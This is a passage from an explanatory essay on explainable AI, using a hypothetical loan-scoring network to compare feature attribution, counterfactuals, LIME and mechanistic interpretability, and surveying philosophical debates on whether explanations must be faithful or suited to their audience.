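# What counts as explaining and understanding an AI system: the dispute and its effect on AI documentation

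## What is explained, to whom, and by which methods

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems intelligible to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. Researchers pursued this aim before the field had its name. In the 1970s, a research program called MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, could list the rules that had led to a diagnosis, and doctors could follow them because people had written them. Most current systems come from machine learning, in which nobody writes the rules. A training procedure instead adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the outputs fit a body of examples.

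Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, call the recent surge of work on explainability a renaissance rather than a new field. They point to the programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced to develop models that people could understand, trust and manage, without a loss of predictive power. Researchers have since produced many methods, but they, philosophers and regulators still disagree about what an explanation of a model must achieve to be adequate.

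### Why trained models are opaque

Engineers can build an AI system without understanding it because they design only part of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. According to *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019), the developer chooses the kind of model (such as a neural network or decision tree), the learning algorithm and the training data, and training determines the final values of the parameters.

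The developer can print out every one of those values, but Zednik gives two reasons why the printout helps so little. First, parameters interact nonlinearly, so the contribution of each depends on the values of the others, and even someone who had them all could hardly predict what a given input would lead to. Second, much of what a network has learned is spread across many parameters. Networks form internal representations of abstract properties of their training data, and some of the regularities they track are too subtle or complex for people to recognise or label.

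A model can also be opaque because it is secret. Sokol and Flach use the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between systems too complex for any human to comprehend and proprietary systems, which their makers may understand while everyone else sees only inputs and outputs. The term "opaque model", or "black box", covers any model whose path from input to output people cannot follow, whether because it is secret, because it is too large or because it does not work in human concepts. If a court ordered a company to hand over a secret list of rules, people could then follow how the system works, but receiving the parameters of a large network would do little to help a person understand it.

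Opacity also depends on the person trying to understand the system. Zednik builds on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, on which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that one could cite to explain what the system does. On this definition, no model is opaque in itself. Sokol and Flach prefer to describe understanding as a continuous spectrum, on which the same model can sit at different points for different people.

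### One refused loan and several questions

A hypothetical bank scores every loan applicant and lends to those who score at least 40. One applicant has a low income and high debt, and the rest of her file is unremarkable. The score comes from a neural network that nobody can interpret, but the staff can give it four versions of her file, changing only income and debt, and record the scores.

| Version of the file | Score | Decision |
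|---|---|---|
| Neither adverse feature | 60 | Approve |
| Low income only | 50 | Approve |
| High debt only | 45 | Approve |
| Low income and high debt | 25 | Refuse |

Her real file is the one in the last row, and she asks the bank to explain. She could mean several things by that. Probably she wants to know what in her file lowered the score to 25. A regulator is more likely to ask how the model behaves in general, over all applicants. Researchers call an answer about one output local and an answer about the whole model global. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026), a paper on black-box algorithms and language, also illustrates the local kind with a rejected loan application. Somebody might instead ask why the bank chose these training data and a pass mark of 40. Answering that requires looking at decisions people made, since the network holds no record of them. Somebody might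 also ask whether the output is right about the world, that is, whether applicants like her do in fact fail to repay.

People can easily draw a wrong conclusion about the world from a correct answer about a model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes an example from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which a model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The data supported this prediction because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. An accurate explanation of the model would have said that asthma lowers the predicted risk. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the treatment that had kept those patients alive. Recognizing this mistake requires knowing something about hospitals as well as the model.

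People who deal with the same system also need to know different things about it. Zednik applies a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues to a loan-scoring system. The teller who types in the data needs to know, for instance, what format to use for a date of birth. The back-office employee who makes the decision needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. An applicant wants to know which factors counted against her, and an examiner wants to know whether the model has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with risk. Only the engineer who has to change the model's behaviour needs to know about the variables inside it. Zednik concludes that for several of these people, making the system transparent depends less on looking inside it, as the black box metaphor suggests, than on looking at the features of the world that its inputs and outputs represent.

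### The methods, tried on the loan

The most direct way to explain a model is to use one that people can read, such as a short rule list or a table of points. Such models are called inherently interpretable. The bank could replace its network with a table that starts every applicant at 60, subtracts 10 for low income and 15 for high debt, and subtracts another 10 for having both. This table reproduces all four scores above, but it might score other applicants differently from the network.

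Lipton distinguishes three things that people mean when they call such a model transparent. Simulatability is a person's ability to predict the model's output for a given input; in Lipton's strict version, the person must be able to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning on its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Linear models have it because one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, which one cannot prove for deep networks. A model can have one of these properties without another, and its type does not guarantee that it is simple enough to follow. A linear model with thousands of inputs has algorithmic transparency but is too large for anyone to simulate, and Lipton notes that an unwieldy rule list may be harder to follow than a compact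 neural network.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the foundations of explainability research, prefer interpretable models where feasible, but say that nobody knows an interpretable design for many modern models, including large language models (the networks behind chatbots). Such models can only be explained post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces an account of the model's output after training. This leaves the model and its predictive performance unchanged, but the account may not match the model. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, write that the full specification of a model and its training data might count as a complete explanation, but no person could take it in, and any explanation a person can take in will be only approximately correct.

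Researchers often describe the quality of an explanation in terms of faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model computes, and plausibility, which is how convincing it is to its audience. Krening and colleagues trained one model to choose actions in a game and another to put the strategy into words by reproducing explanations that human players had given. Lipton remarks that the second model's explanations may be plausible and still not describe how the first model decides.

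#### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. For images the result is often a heatmap that marks the pixels most responsible for a classification. For tables of data the best-known method is SHAP, which rests on a scheme that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The idea is to bring in the features one at a time, note how far each moves the score when it enters, and average over all the orders in which they could have entered. As a formula, the share of feature *i* among *n* features is

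φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S runs through every set of features other than *i*, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S take the applicant's real values and the rest take ordinary ones. The weight in the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features there are two orders, so each weight is one half.

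| Order of entry | Credited to low income | Credited to high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 60 to 50: −10 | 50 to 25: −25 |
| Debt first, then income | 45 to 25: −20 | 60 to 45: −15 |
| Average | −15 | −20 |

Under the points rule above, low income alone takes off 10 points and high debt alone takes off 15. The combination takes off another 10, which Shapley's scheme splits evenly between them, so low income gets −15 and high debt −20. These add up to −35, exactly the drop from 60 to 25. The scheme's values always add up to the full difference.

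The method is appealing largely because it only requires querying the model, without access to its internals. The calculation uses a score for every combination of features. There are four combinations here, but twenty features would produce more than a million, so software usually estimates the shares. The calculation also starts from a reference file, and a different reference would have given different numbers. This is one source of the conflicts between attribution methods.

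#### Counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. The applicant would have scored 45 with an ordinary income and her present debt, or 50 with an ordinary debt and her present income. Either change alone would have led to approval.

The Shapley figures and the counterfactual account weigh debt and income differently, but both are correct because they answer different questions. The Shapley figures divide up the 35-point gap between her score and that of a file with neither adverse feature, attributing 20 points to debt and 15 to income. The counterfactual account identifies the changes that would bring her score up to the pass mark of 40, and it treats the two features as equal because removing either is enough. The harm comes when someone reads one as the other. Suppose she takes the −15 for income to be what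 she would gain by earning more. She would expect a score of 40, which just passes, but the model would give her 45. If the pass mark were 42, she would wrongly conclude that a better income would not be enough to pass.

A third true answer is global. As far as these two features go, the model refuses only applicants who have both. Neither the pair of Shapley values nor the counterfactual includes this rule, although it may be what a regulator most wants to know.

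All three answers concern only the model. Lipton observes that a borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing her spending. This would satisfy a counterfactual based on the ratio but would not make her more likely to repay the bank.

#### Mechanistic interpretability and chain of thought

Attribution and counterfactuals treat the network as a device to query, while mechanistic interpretability tries to find the steps inside a trained network that compute its outputs. In the loan case, its practitioners would want to know how the network imposes the extra 10 points, including which internal signals represent income and debt and where those signals combine. Barez and colleagues trace the modern work to studies of image networks around 2014, which found that early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. By mid-2024,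 researchers could use sparse autoencoders to extract such features from language models with billions of parameters. These auxiliary networks re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

A network can contain information that it does not use. Researchers might be able to recover the applicant's postcode from the network's internal activity even if the postcode does not affect her score. So they also alter the part of the network they think is responsible and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

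Language models have made another kind of account common, the chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. If the bank gave the applicant's file to a language model, the text might mention her low income and high debt, call the combination risky and end in a refusal. Moshkovitz and colleagues list chain of thought among the post hoc techniques, although the model itself writes the text before it answers. The text can read like a report of the model's reasoning without being a faithful one. Lipton made a similar point about people in 2016, when he wrote that the processes by which they make decisions may be distinct from those by which they explain them.

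### A field without agreed terms

Lipton's paper argued early on that the field had not said what it was trying to achieve. He wrote that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word. Either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested the latter.

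Authors' reasons for wanting interpretability varied as much as their definitions of it. They wanted to establish trust, find causes, learn whether a model would still work under new conditions, inform a human decision-maker, or check for unfairness. These aims have different requirements. Lipton argued that if trust is just confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy without interpretation. He found a common pattern in the motives, which was that people ask for interpretation when the measure a model optimises leaves out something they care about. A hiring model, for example, should respect ethics and the law but trains only on productivity. He asked that every claim of interpretability first fix a definition, and that anyone offering a post hoc method state its objective and give evidence that the method meets it. He also warned that methods tuned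 to please their users could produce plausible but misleading explanations.

Definitions have not converged in the ten years since. Sokol and Flach counted seventeen common terms, from "intelligibility" to "sensemaking", which authors often use interchangeably. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles with user studies and found no unified operational definition. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) also finds that some authors separate interpretability from explainability while others treat them as one.

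Some current usages nearly contradict each other. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) uses "explainable AI" for methods that account for a black box with a second, approximate model or with importance scores, and "interpretable" for transparent models. Barez and colleagues use "interpretability" for the effort to understand what any network, including a black box, has learned. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* reserves "explainability" for mathematical unambiguity, which it considers impossible for opaque statistical systems. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) proposes another definition, under which a full understanding of a model also depends on access to it, the release of its code, and its documentation.

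The best figures come from Moshkovitz and colleagues, who had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, and only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. These numbers are rough, since the researchers checked a sample of just 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them. Researchers may also share an informal understanding of the goal without defining it formally. But in the same team's survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% named not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as a difficulty in their work, as one would expect if nobody had told them what the explanation was for.

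Researchers have partly agreed on distinctions, though not on the terms for them. The distinction between local and global explanations is now standard, and so is the one between models that are readable by design and explanations produced afterwards. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still takes its distinction between interpretability and explainability from Lipton. Such distinctions resolve part of the dispute. The applicant's two answers stopped conflicting once each was matched to the question it answered. But the distinctions do not determine which of the questions the bank has to answer, or how accurate and how readable the answer must be.

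Somebody has to decide in practice what counts as explaining an AI system, because developers write their answers down in AI documentation. This documentation is a developer's written account of a model or system, covering such things as its intended use, test results and limits. It includes model cards, which are short structured documents on a single model; system cards, which are longer reports on a deployed system and its safeguards; and the technical files that laws require.

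There are four competing positions on what makes an explanation adequate. The first is that an explanation that misdescribes the model's computation fails, however much people like it. The second is that an explanation must serve the purpose of the particular people who need it. The third, from a more legal and ethical tradition, is that whoever makes a decision owes the person it affects reasons that she can contest. The fourth is that explanation is unnecessary, because thorough testing of what a system does can take its place.

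## The view that an explanation must be true to the model's workings

Some researchers hold that an explanation of a model must be faithful, meaning true to how the model works, before its plausibility matters. They judge it as one would judge a mechanic's account of why a car will not start. If the mechanic names the wrong part, the explanation has failed, even if it satisfies the owner.

### Why a convincing explanation can do harm

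In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that language-processing researchers often conflate faithfulness and plausibility. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

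A plausible explanation that is untrue to the model can be worse than no explanation. Suppose a bank's network for scoring loan applications has learned to take points off for a foreign place of birth, and the bank has trained a second program to write explanations by imitating its loan officers. The officers usually write about income and debt, so the program does too. An examiner looking for discrimination finds these explanations sensible and doesn't test the network. Without any explanation, she would have known that she still had to test it, for instance by changing the place of birth in a file and watching the score. This argument assumes that there is an error to find and that the examiner takes the text to describe the network. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that plausibility is useful for other purposes.

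Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot be asked to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell by reading it would already understand the model. Nor is an explanation shown to be faithful when it helps users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

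Researchers therefore test explanations against the model. In an erasure test, they delete the words that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests rest on assumptions. One is that each part of the input contributes independently. This is false even for the loan network, which adds an extra penalty for the combination. Another common assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.

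Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be strictly faithful, because an explanation simpler than the model loses information and will go wrong for some inputs. They instead want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of the inputs.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, drew the more radical conclusion that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions when a readable model would do. She objects to building a second, simpler model to imitate the black box. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. If the second model always agreed with the original, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. So it must disagree somewhere. An explaining model that agrees with the original 90% of the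 time is wrong 10% of the time, and someone who does not know which explanations are wrong cannot rely on any of them.

The bank could partly address this problem by running both models on the applicant's file and checking that the outputs match. But two models can produce the same output using different factors, and Rudin considers this the bigger problem. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that used race, among other factors, to predict COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of the predictions of a model that doesn't. She suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions".

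Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to models that stand in for the original over its whole range, not to every statement about a black box. "With an ordinary income you would have scored 45" leaves out a great deal, but it is exactly true of the loan network, because the staff ran that file through it. Her objection to relying on counterfactuals is different. People who make high-stakes decisions often have to combine a score with information the model never received, and a counterfactual does not tell them how. For example, COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. They could see it at once in a readable model.

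Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as the entries in a loan file. Her best-known evidence is a model with three rules, which a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Its rates of correct and mistaken predictions are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

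This comparison supports her less than it seems to, because by her own account experts designed COMPAS by hand. Matching COMPAS shows that a short rule list can replace one commercial product, but not that it can match the best opaque model machine learning can produce. Her other evidence is more relevant. She reports that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predict reoffending about equally accurately, under many definitions of it. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting results, finding errors in the data and trying again, and its most accurate models were simple.

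These cases make the premise credible for loans and criminal records, but they date from 2018 or earlier, and Rudin chose them from her own field. More recent authors are less confident that the premise holds generally. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that models designed to be interpretable may perform worse, which they call an "interpretability tax", though they do not measure it. The question hardly arises for chatbots, since nobody knows an interpretable design for large language models, according to Moshkovitz and colleagues. To get better evidence, Rudin proposed requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. She also considered a stricter rule, which would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally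 accurate interpretable model exists.

Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to test explanations from "inherently interpretable" models as strictly as any others. Some researchers had treated attention weights, which determine how much a language model draws on each word of its input, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

### The mechanistic version

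Researchers in mechanistic interpretability still require faithful explanations, but for networks that nobody can replace with a rule list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field as one whose explanations must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

Suppose a researcher explains the loan network as follows. One internal signal tracks low income and takes off 10 points, and another tracks high debt and takes off 15. A further unit switches on only when both signals are present and takes off another 10.

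A model-level account explains the network's output and leaves aside the product built around it. The researcher's account explains the score of 25 but not the refusal, which also depends on a pass mark that the bank chose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit this limitation, because people deal with whole systems, which can behave in ways that the model alone does not explain.

"Ontic" means that the things the account mentions really exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a failure is the claim that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. In the loan case, there must really be a pattern of activity that represents high debt. They adopt three tests for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. First, it must be possible to read the applicant's debt from the pattern. Second, removing that information must make the network worse at its task. Third, copying the pattern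 from the run for an indebted applicant's file into the run for an ordinary file must make the network treat the ordinary applicant as indebted, which would pull her score from 60 towards 45.

A causal-mechanistic account describes how a model gets from input to output, step by step and without gaps. "The network refuses applicants who have both features" describes a regularity, and "the extra penalty is there to prevent defaults" gives a purpose. Both may be true, but neither explains how the network gets from the applicant's file to the output of 25.

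An account is falsifiable if some result would show it to be wrong. The researcher's account predicts that switching off the last unit will raise the applicant's score from 25 to 35 and leave the scores of the other three versions unchanged. If her score stays at 25, the account is false.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that, at each layer *i* of the network, the intermediate values *s*(i) it implies closely match the actual values *x*(i) over a given range of inputs. The bank's table of points is behaviourally faithful for the four versions of the file. The scores alone cannot establish whether it is explanatorily faithful, because that depends on what happens inside the network.

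Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network contains an orderly process for an explanation to be faithful to. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. Similarly, they argue, a network could hardly predict unseen cases so well without having captured real structure, and an explanation that correctly predicts the activity at every layer has probably found that structure. Whether only one explanation could pass such a test is a separate dispute. Even if the argument works, the network might rely on concepts that no human can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that people can understand the structure "explanatory optimism". They say that their field depends on at least a weak form of it, but offer no argument that it is true.

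People who hold this view make one concession to those who think explanations should suit their users. They accept that the user's purpose determines how precise and detailed an explanation should be, as long as the details are true. A safety guarantee, for example, needs more precision than a rough adjustment of the model.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, reach a similar position by considering what society needs. They argue that most explainability research uses a divide-and-conquer strategy, and so fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, which people need to know to judge whether it is safe. A bank with feature attributions for a thousand past applicants might still be unable to predict how its network would treat an unusual one. Kästner and Crook want researchers to look for the functional organisation of AI systems with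 the coordinated strategies that biologists use to discover mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites them on the scientific method that explanations for theorists require, and treats explanations for non-specialists as a different goal. One can therefore accept their programme without having a view on what the bank should tell the applicant.

### Whether science already has the right kind of explanation

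Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that neural networks are already explainable because standard philosophical accounts of scientific explanation apply to them. The philosopher Andrés Páez disputes this in *Axe the X in XAI*, concentrating on their use of Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological account. In that account, one explains an event by deducing it from general laws and particular conditions. For instance, one can explain the length of a flagpole's shadow by deducing it from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of trigonometry.

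For a network, Erasmus and colleagues treat the weights and architecture as the laws and the input as the conditions, and the output follows by deduction. They argue that complexity does not affect whether something is an explanation. Replacing a law with a hundred smaller laws that together entail it makes the deduction harder to follow, but it is still a deduction. They add that they do not claim such an explanation would be a good one.

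Páez replies that their thesis is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, and false if the claim is that somebody can always give a true description of how the output came about. One of his weaker objections is that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, because many different settings would have fitted the training data equally well. That is a good reason to doubt that the data determine the weights, but the bank does not need to infer them from the data, because it can read its particular network's weights from a file.

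He is more convincing about laws. Hempel required laws to be general, and excluded statements that merely combine facts about particular cases. A list of one network's weights looks much more like such a statement than a law. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, also doubt that a network instantiates a law, and add that the proposal is unconnected to what explainability researchers do.

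Erasmus and colleagues also apply causal accounts of explanation, in which explaining an event means tracing the physical processes or mechanisms behind it. Páez objects that a network is a mathematical structure whose nodes pass numbers to each other, so describing it in terms of causes is only an analogy. He allows that theories of counterfactual dependence, in which an explanation shows what would have happened if something had been different, would suit networks better. The mechanistic tests on the loan network need only counterfactual dependence, because the researcher changes an internal value and records what happens to the score.

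Even if Erasmus and colleagues are right about the word "explanation", their result is of little use to anyone who wants to understand a model. The bank could give the applicant every weight in the network along with her file, and the score of 25 would follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe such a complete trace as a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input, but they don't consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

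### The objection from idealization

Scientists often explain things with models they know are false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its quantity and temperature, and the model behind it assumes that the molecules don't interact. Real molecules do interact, and the van der Waals equation, which accounts for this, is more accurate over a wider range of conditions. Yet students who learn the simpler law seem to understand gases better than before.

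The philosopher Will Fleisher used such cases in 2022 to defend post hoc explanations. He accepts Rudin's premises that an explaining model computes something different from the original and sometimes disagrees with it, but he denies that it therefore gives no significant understanding. On his account, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. A deliberately false model can contain such information. Leaving things out makes the model simple enough to follow, setting a factor to zero can mark it as unimportant, and ignoring some real influences makes the one that matters to the user easier to see.

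His main example is LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, runs them through the black box and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original. In the loan case, a formula fitted only to the applicant's file and the two versions that each differ from it in one feature would start at 70 and subtract 20 for low income and 25 for high debt.

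| Version of the file | Network's score | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| Low income and high debt (her file) | 25 | 25 |
| Low income only | 50 | 50 |
| High debt only | 45 | 45 |
| Neither adverse feature | 60 | 70 |

The formula misdescribes the network because it leaves out the extra penalty for the combination. But it correctly shows that an ordinary income would gain the applicant 20 points and an ordinary debt 25. Fleisher also cites a case in which LIME exposed a fault in a classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was responding to snow in the background. So an explanation can help someone find an error without being perfectly faithful.

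Philosophers who hold a factive account of understanding can accept these examples and say that the true part of each explanation provided the understanding. The classifier was responding to snow. The assumption that molecules do not interact is false, but physicists use it to convey the truth that the interactions make almost no difference in ordinary conditions. Similarly, the applicant understands the network better because the formula gives the right result for each single change. If she infers that fixing both problems would bring her score to 70, she has misunderstood the network, which would give her 60.

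The philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski hold a factive view, and equate understanding with the ability to draw correct inferences about what would happen if things were different. Páez, who defends a more pragmatic account, objects that many of these inferences are impossible to check. This is a serious problem for theories about the climate or the economy, but much less so for the loan network, because the staff can check an inference by changing the file and running the network again.

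This reply brings the two sides close together, because Fleisher thinks only some falsehoods help and the factivist allows an explanation to leave things out. Both require the user to be able to tell what the approximation gets right from what it gets wrong. Physicists can do this with the ideal gas law because they know the conditions in which it holds, have a better equation for other conditions, and can measure the pressure of a gas without relying on either equation.

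Users of post hoc explanations are usually in a worse position. Schuster and Boge point out that there is typically no known correct explanation to check a method's answer against, and they warn that such methods may give an illusion of understanding. Developers can measure how often the formula and the network agree on similar files, and LIME indicates when it cannot find a reasonable fit. But agreement on outputs doesn't show that the formula uses the same features as the network. The applicant is worse off than the developers, because she may see only the numbers −20 and −25, with no warning against adding them up. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Kaur and colleagues that found experts are also prone to trust explanations too much.

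Fleisher concedes much of this, noting that different methods often disagree about which features mattered and that successful uses may be rare at present. His argument refutes the claim that an approximate explanation can never give real understanding, but it is not a reason to trust a particular explanation without further evidence.

Schuster and Boge propose to look for that evidence in robustness. A single method should give consistent explanations in related cases, and different methods should agree. They acknowledge that all the methods could agree and still be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to grade faithfulness by region of the inputs comes closer to what physicists have for the gas law, since users would know where an explanation holds. The bank could note beside the formula in the table that it is accurate if you change your income or your debt, but not if you change both.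 The staff needed only four runs of the network to find that out. For a file with many features, they could not try every combination and would have to choose which to test.

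## The view that adequacy depends on the audience and its purpose

The bank's staff can try only some of the possible changes to an applicant's file, and which ones are worth trying depends on what somebody wants to know. Pragmatists about explanation conclude from this that nobody can judge whether an explanation is adequate without knowing who it is for and what that person needs to do with it.

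### Three people ask about one file

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave this view its classic form in *The Scientific Image* (1980), where he treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question. According to AcaWiki's summary of his account, *The pragmatic theory of explanation*, such a question has three parts, which van Fraassen writes as Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. The topic, P, is the fact that somebody wants explained. The contrast class, X, contains the alternatives the person has in mind, as in "why this rather than that?" The relevance relation, R, determines what kind of information would count as an answer. People rarely state X and R, so the listener has to work them out from the context.

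The refused applicant, the bank's engineer and a regulator could all ask "Why this result?" about the same file and mean different things.

| Who asks | The full question | What counts as relevant | An answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did you refuse me rather than approve me? | Things in her file that she could change | She has both low income and high debt, and with only one of them she would have passed |
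| Engineer | Why is the score 25 rather than the 35 that the two separate penalties would give? | Parts of the network | A unit that responds only to the combination takes off another 10 points |
| Regulator | Why did the bank refuse her rather than another applicant with equally high debt? | Rules that hold for all applicants | As far as these two features go, the model refuses only people who have both |

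If the network really contains such a unit, all three answers are true. But the applicant could not use the engineer's answer, and the applicant's answer would not be enough for the engineer to repair the network.

Someone who asks a why-question also assumes, sometimes wrongly, that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her rather than her brother, when it refused him too, the staff should correct the question instead of answering it.

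Someone who thinks explanations must be faithful can accept most of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that traditional theories are not threatened if people merely want different facts explained. One audience may care about the photoelectric effect and another about how the sun deflects starlight. The threat comes from the stronger claim that, even once what needs explaining is fully specified, whether an answer explains it still depends on people's interests. According to the encyclopedia, it is natural to read van Fraassen as making the stronger claim.

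### What people expect of an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller 2017, published in a journal in 2019) reviews more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. Miller complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. In *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller and colleagues had compared this to inmates running the asylum, because the people who know a model best are badly placed to judge what would help a layperson.

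Miller found that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they mention only the first. Miller and colleagues note that this makes the designer's job easier in one way, because the answer only has to cover the difference between the two cases. The bank can leave out everything in the applicant's file that did not keep her from being approved. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, credit this finding with inspiring many researchers to work on counterfactual explanations. But the designer must first find out which alternative the person has in mind. If the applicant wonders why the bank did not offer her a smaller loan, telling her how to reach the pass mark will not answer her question. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), which deals with robots that plan their actions, takes the alternative to be any plan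 that would make sense given what the person believes about the robot.

Explanations are also selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and they pick one or two causes out of many. A refusal letter should therefore be short, even if the network uses hundreds of features. Somebody then has to decide which features to mention, and Miller warns that cognitive biases influence such choices.

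Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. If the bank tells the applicant that most people with her income and debt fail to repay, she will probably want to know why they do. The network does not contain the answer, because it has only learned that these features tend to go with unpaid loans. A designer who supplies a cause to satisfy her is making a separate claim about the world and needs separate evidence for it.

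Finally, explanations are social. The explainer shares knowledge in a conversation and adjusts the explanation to what the listener seems to believe. Suppose a loan applicant thinks an old missed payment ruined her chances. A good loan officer would tell her that it made no difference, but a standard list of the most important features would not mention it. Liao and Varshney conclude that explanation systems need to be interactive.

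Miller studied mainly everyday explanations of particular events, so his findings are a better guide to what the applicant needs than to what the engineer or the regulator needs. His findings also describe how people explain things, which may differ from how they should, and a bank that closely copied human explainers would also copy their biases.

### Explainable to whom, and for what

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, turn the pragmatist idea into a definition of explainability. In a given conversational context, a phenomenon (such as a model or a single prediction) is explainable by a particular explainer to a particular audience to the extent that the explainer can give the audience the information it needs to draw the inferences about the phenomenon required for the purposes that matter in that context.

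Applying the definition requires identifying the audience, why they need an explanation, what they must be able to infer, what information would let them infer it, and who will provide it. Suppose the applicant wants to get a loan next year. She must be able to infer what would happen if she paid off her debt, so she needs to know that she would then score 50. The bank's staff can tell her this.

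The purposes in the definition are those of the people discussing whether the system is explainable, and the audience may not share them. In Nyrup and Robinson's example, a man with a broken fridge says that his friend Jill understands it. He is right if Jill could repair it, even if she doesn't want to. On their account, a regulator can likewise insist that the applicant be able to spot an error in her file, even if she only wanted an apology. Zednik, by contrast, starts from the questions that people in each role want answered.

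They test the definition on a model built at a military hospital in Beijing. It predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months, and it was right for 88% of patients outside its training data. Eight of those patients regained consciousness although doctors had scored them below the legal threshold for withdrawing life support, and the model had predicted seven of the eight recoveries. It is a linear formula with nine inputs, each a clinical fact or a measurement of brain activity that a neuroscientist would recognise. Its developers said it had good interpretability.

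Nyrup and Robinson agree about research, because neuroscientists can easily compare the formula with earlier findings. They disagree about a physician deciding whether to use the model at a new hospital with different patients. She needs to know whether the correlations in the formula will hold there. Some of them involve a group of brain areas called the default mode network, whose activity varies with depression, antidepressants, childhood poverty and much else. Nobody knows whether such differences would make the predictions less accurate.

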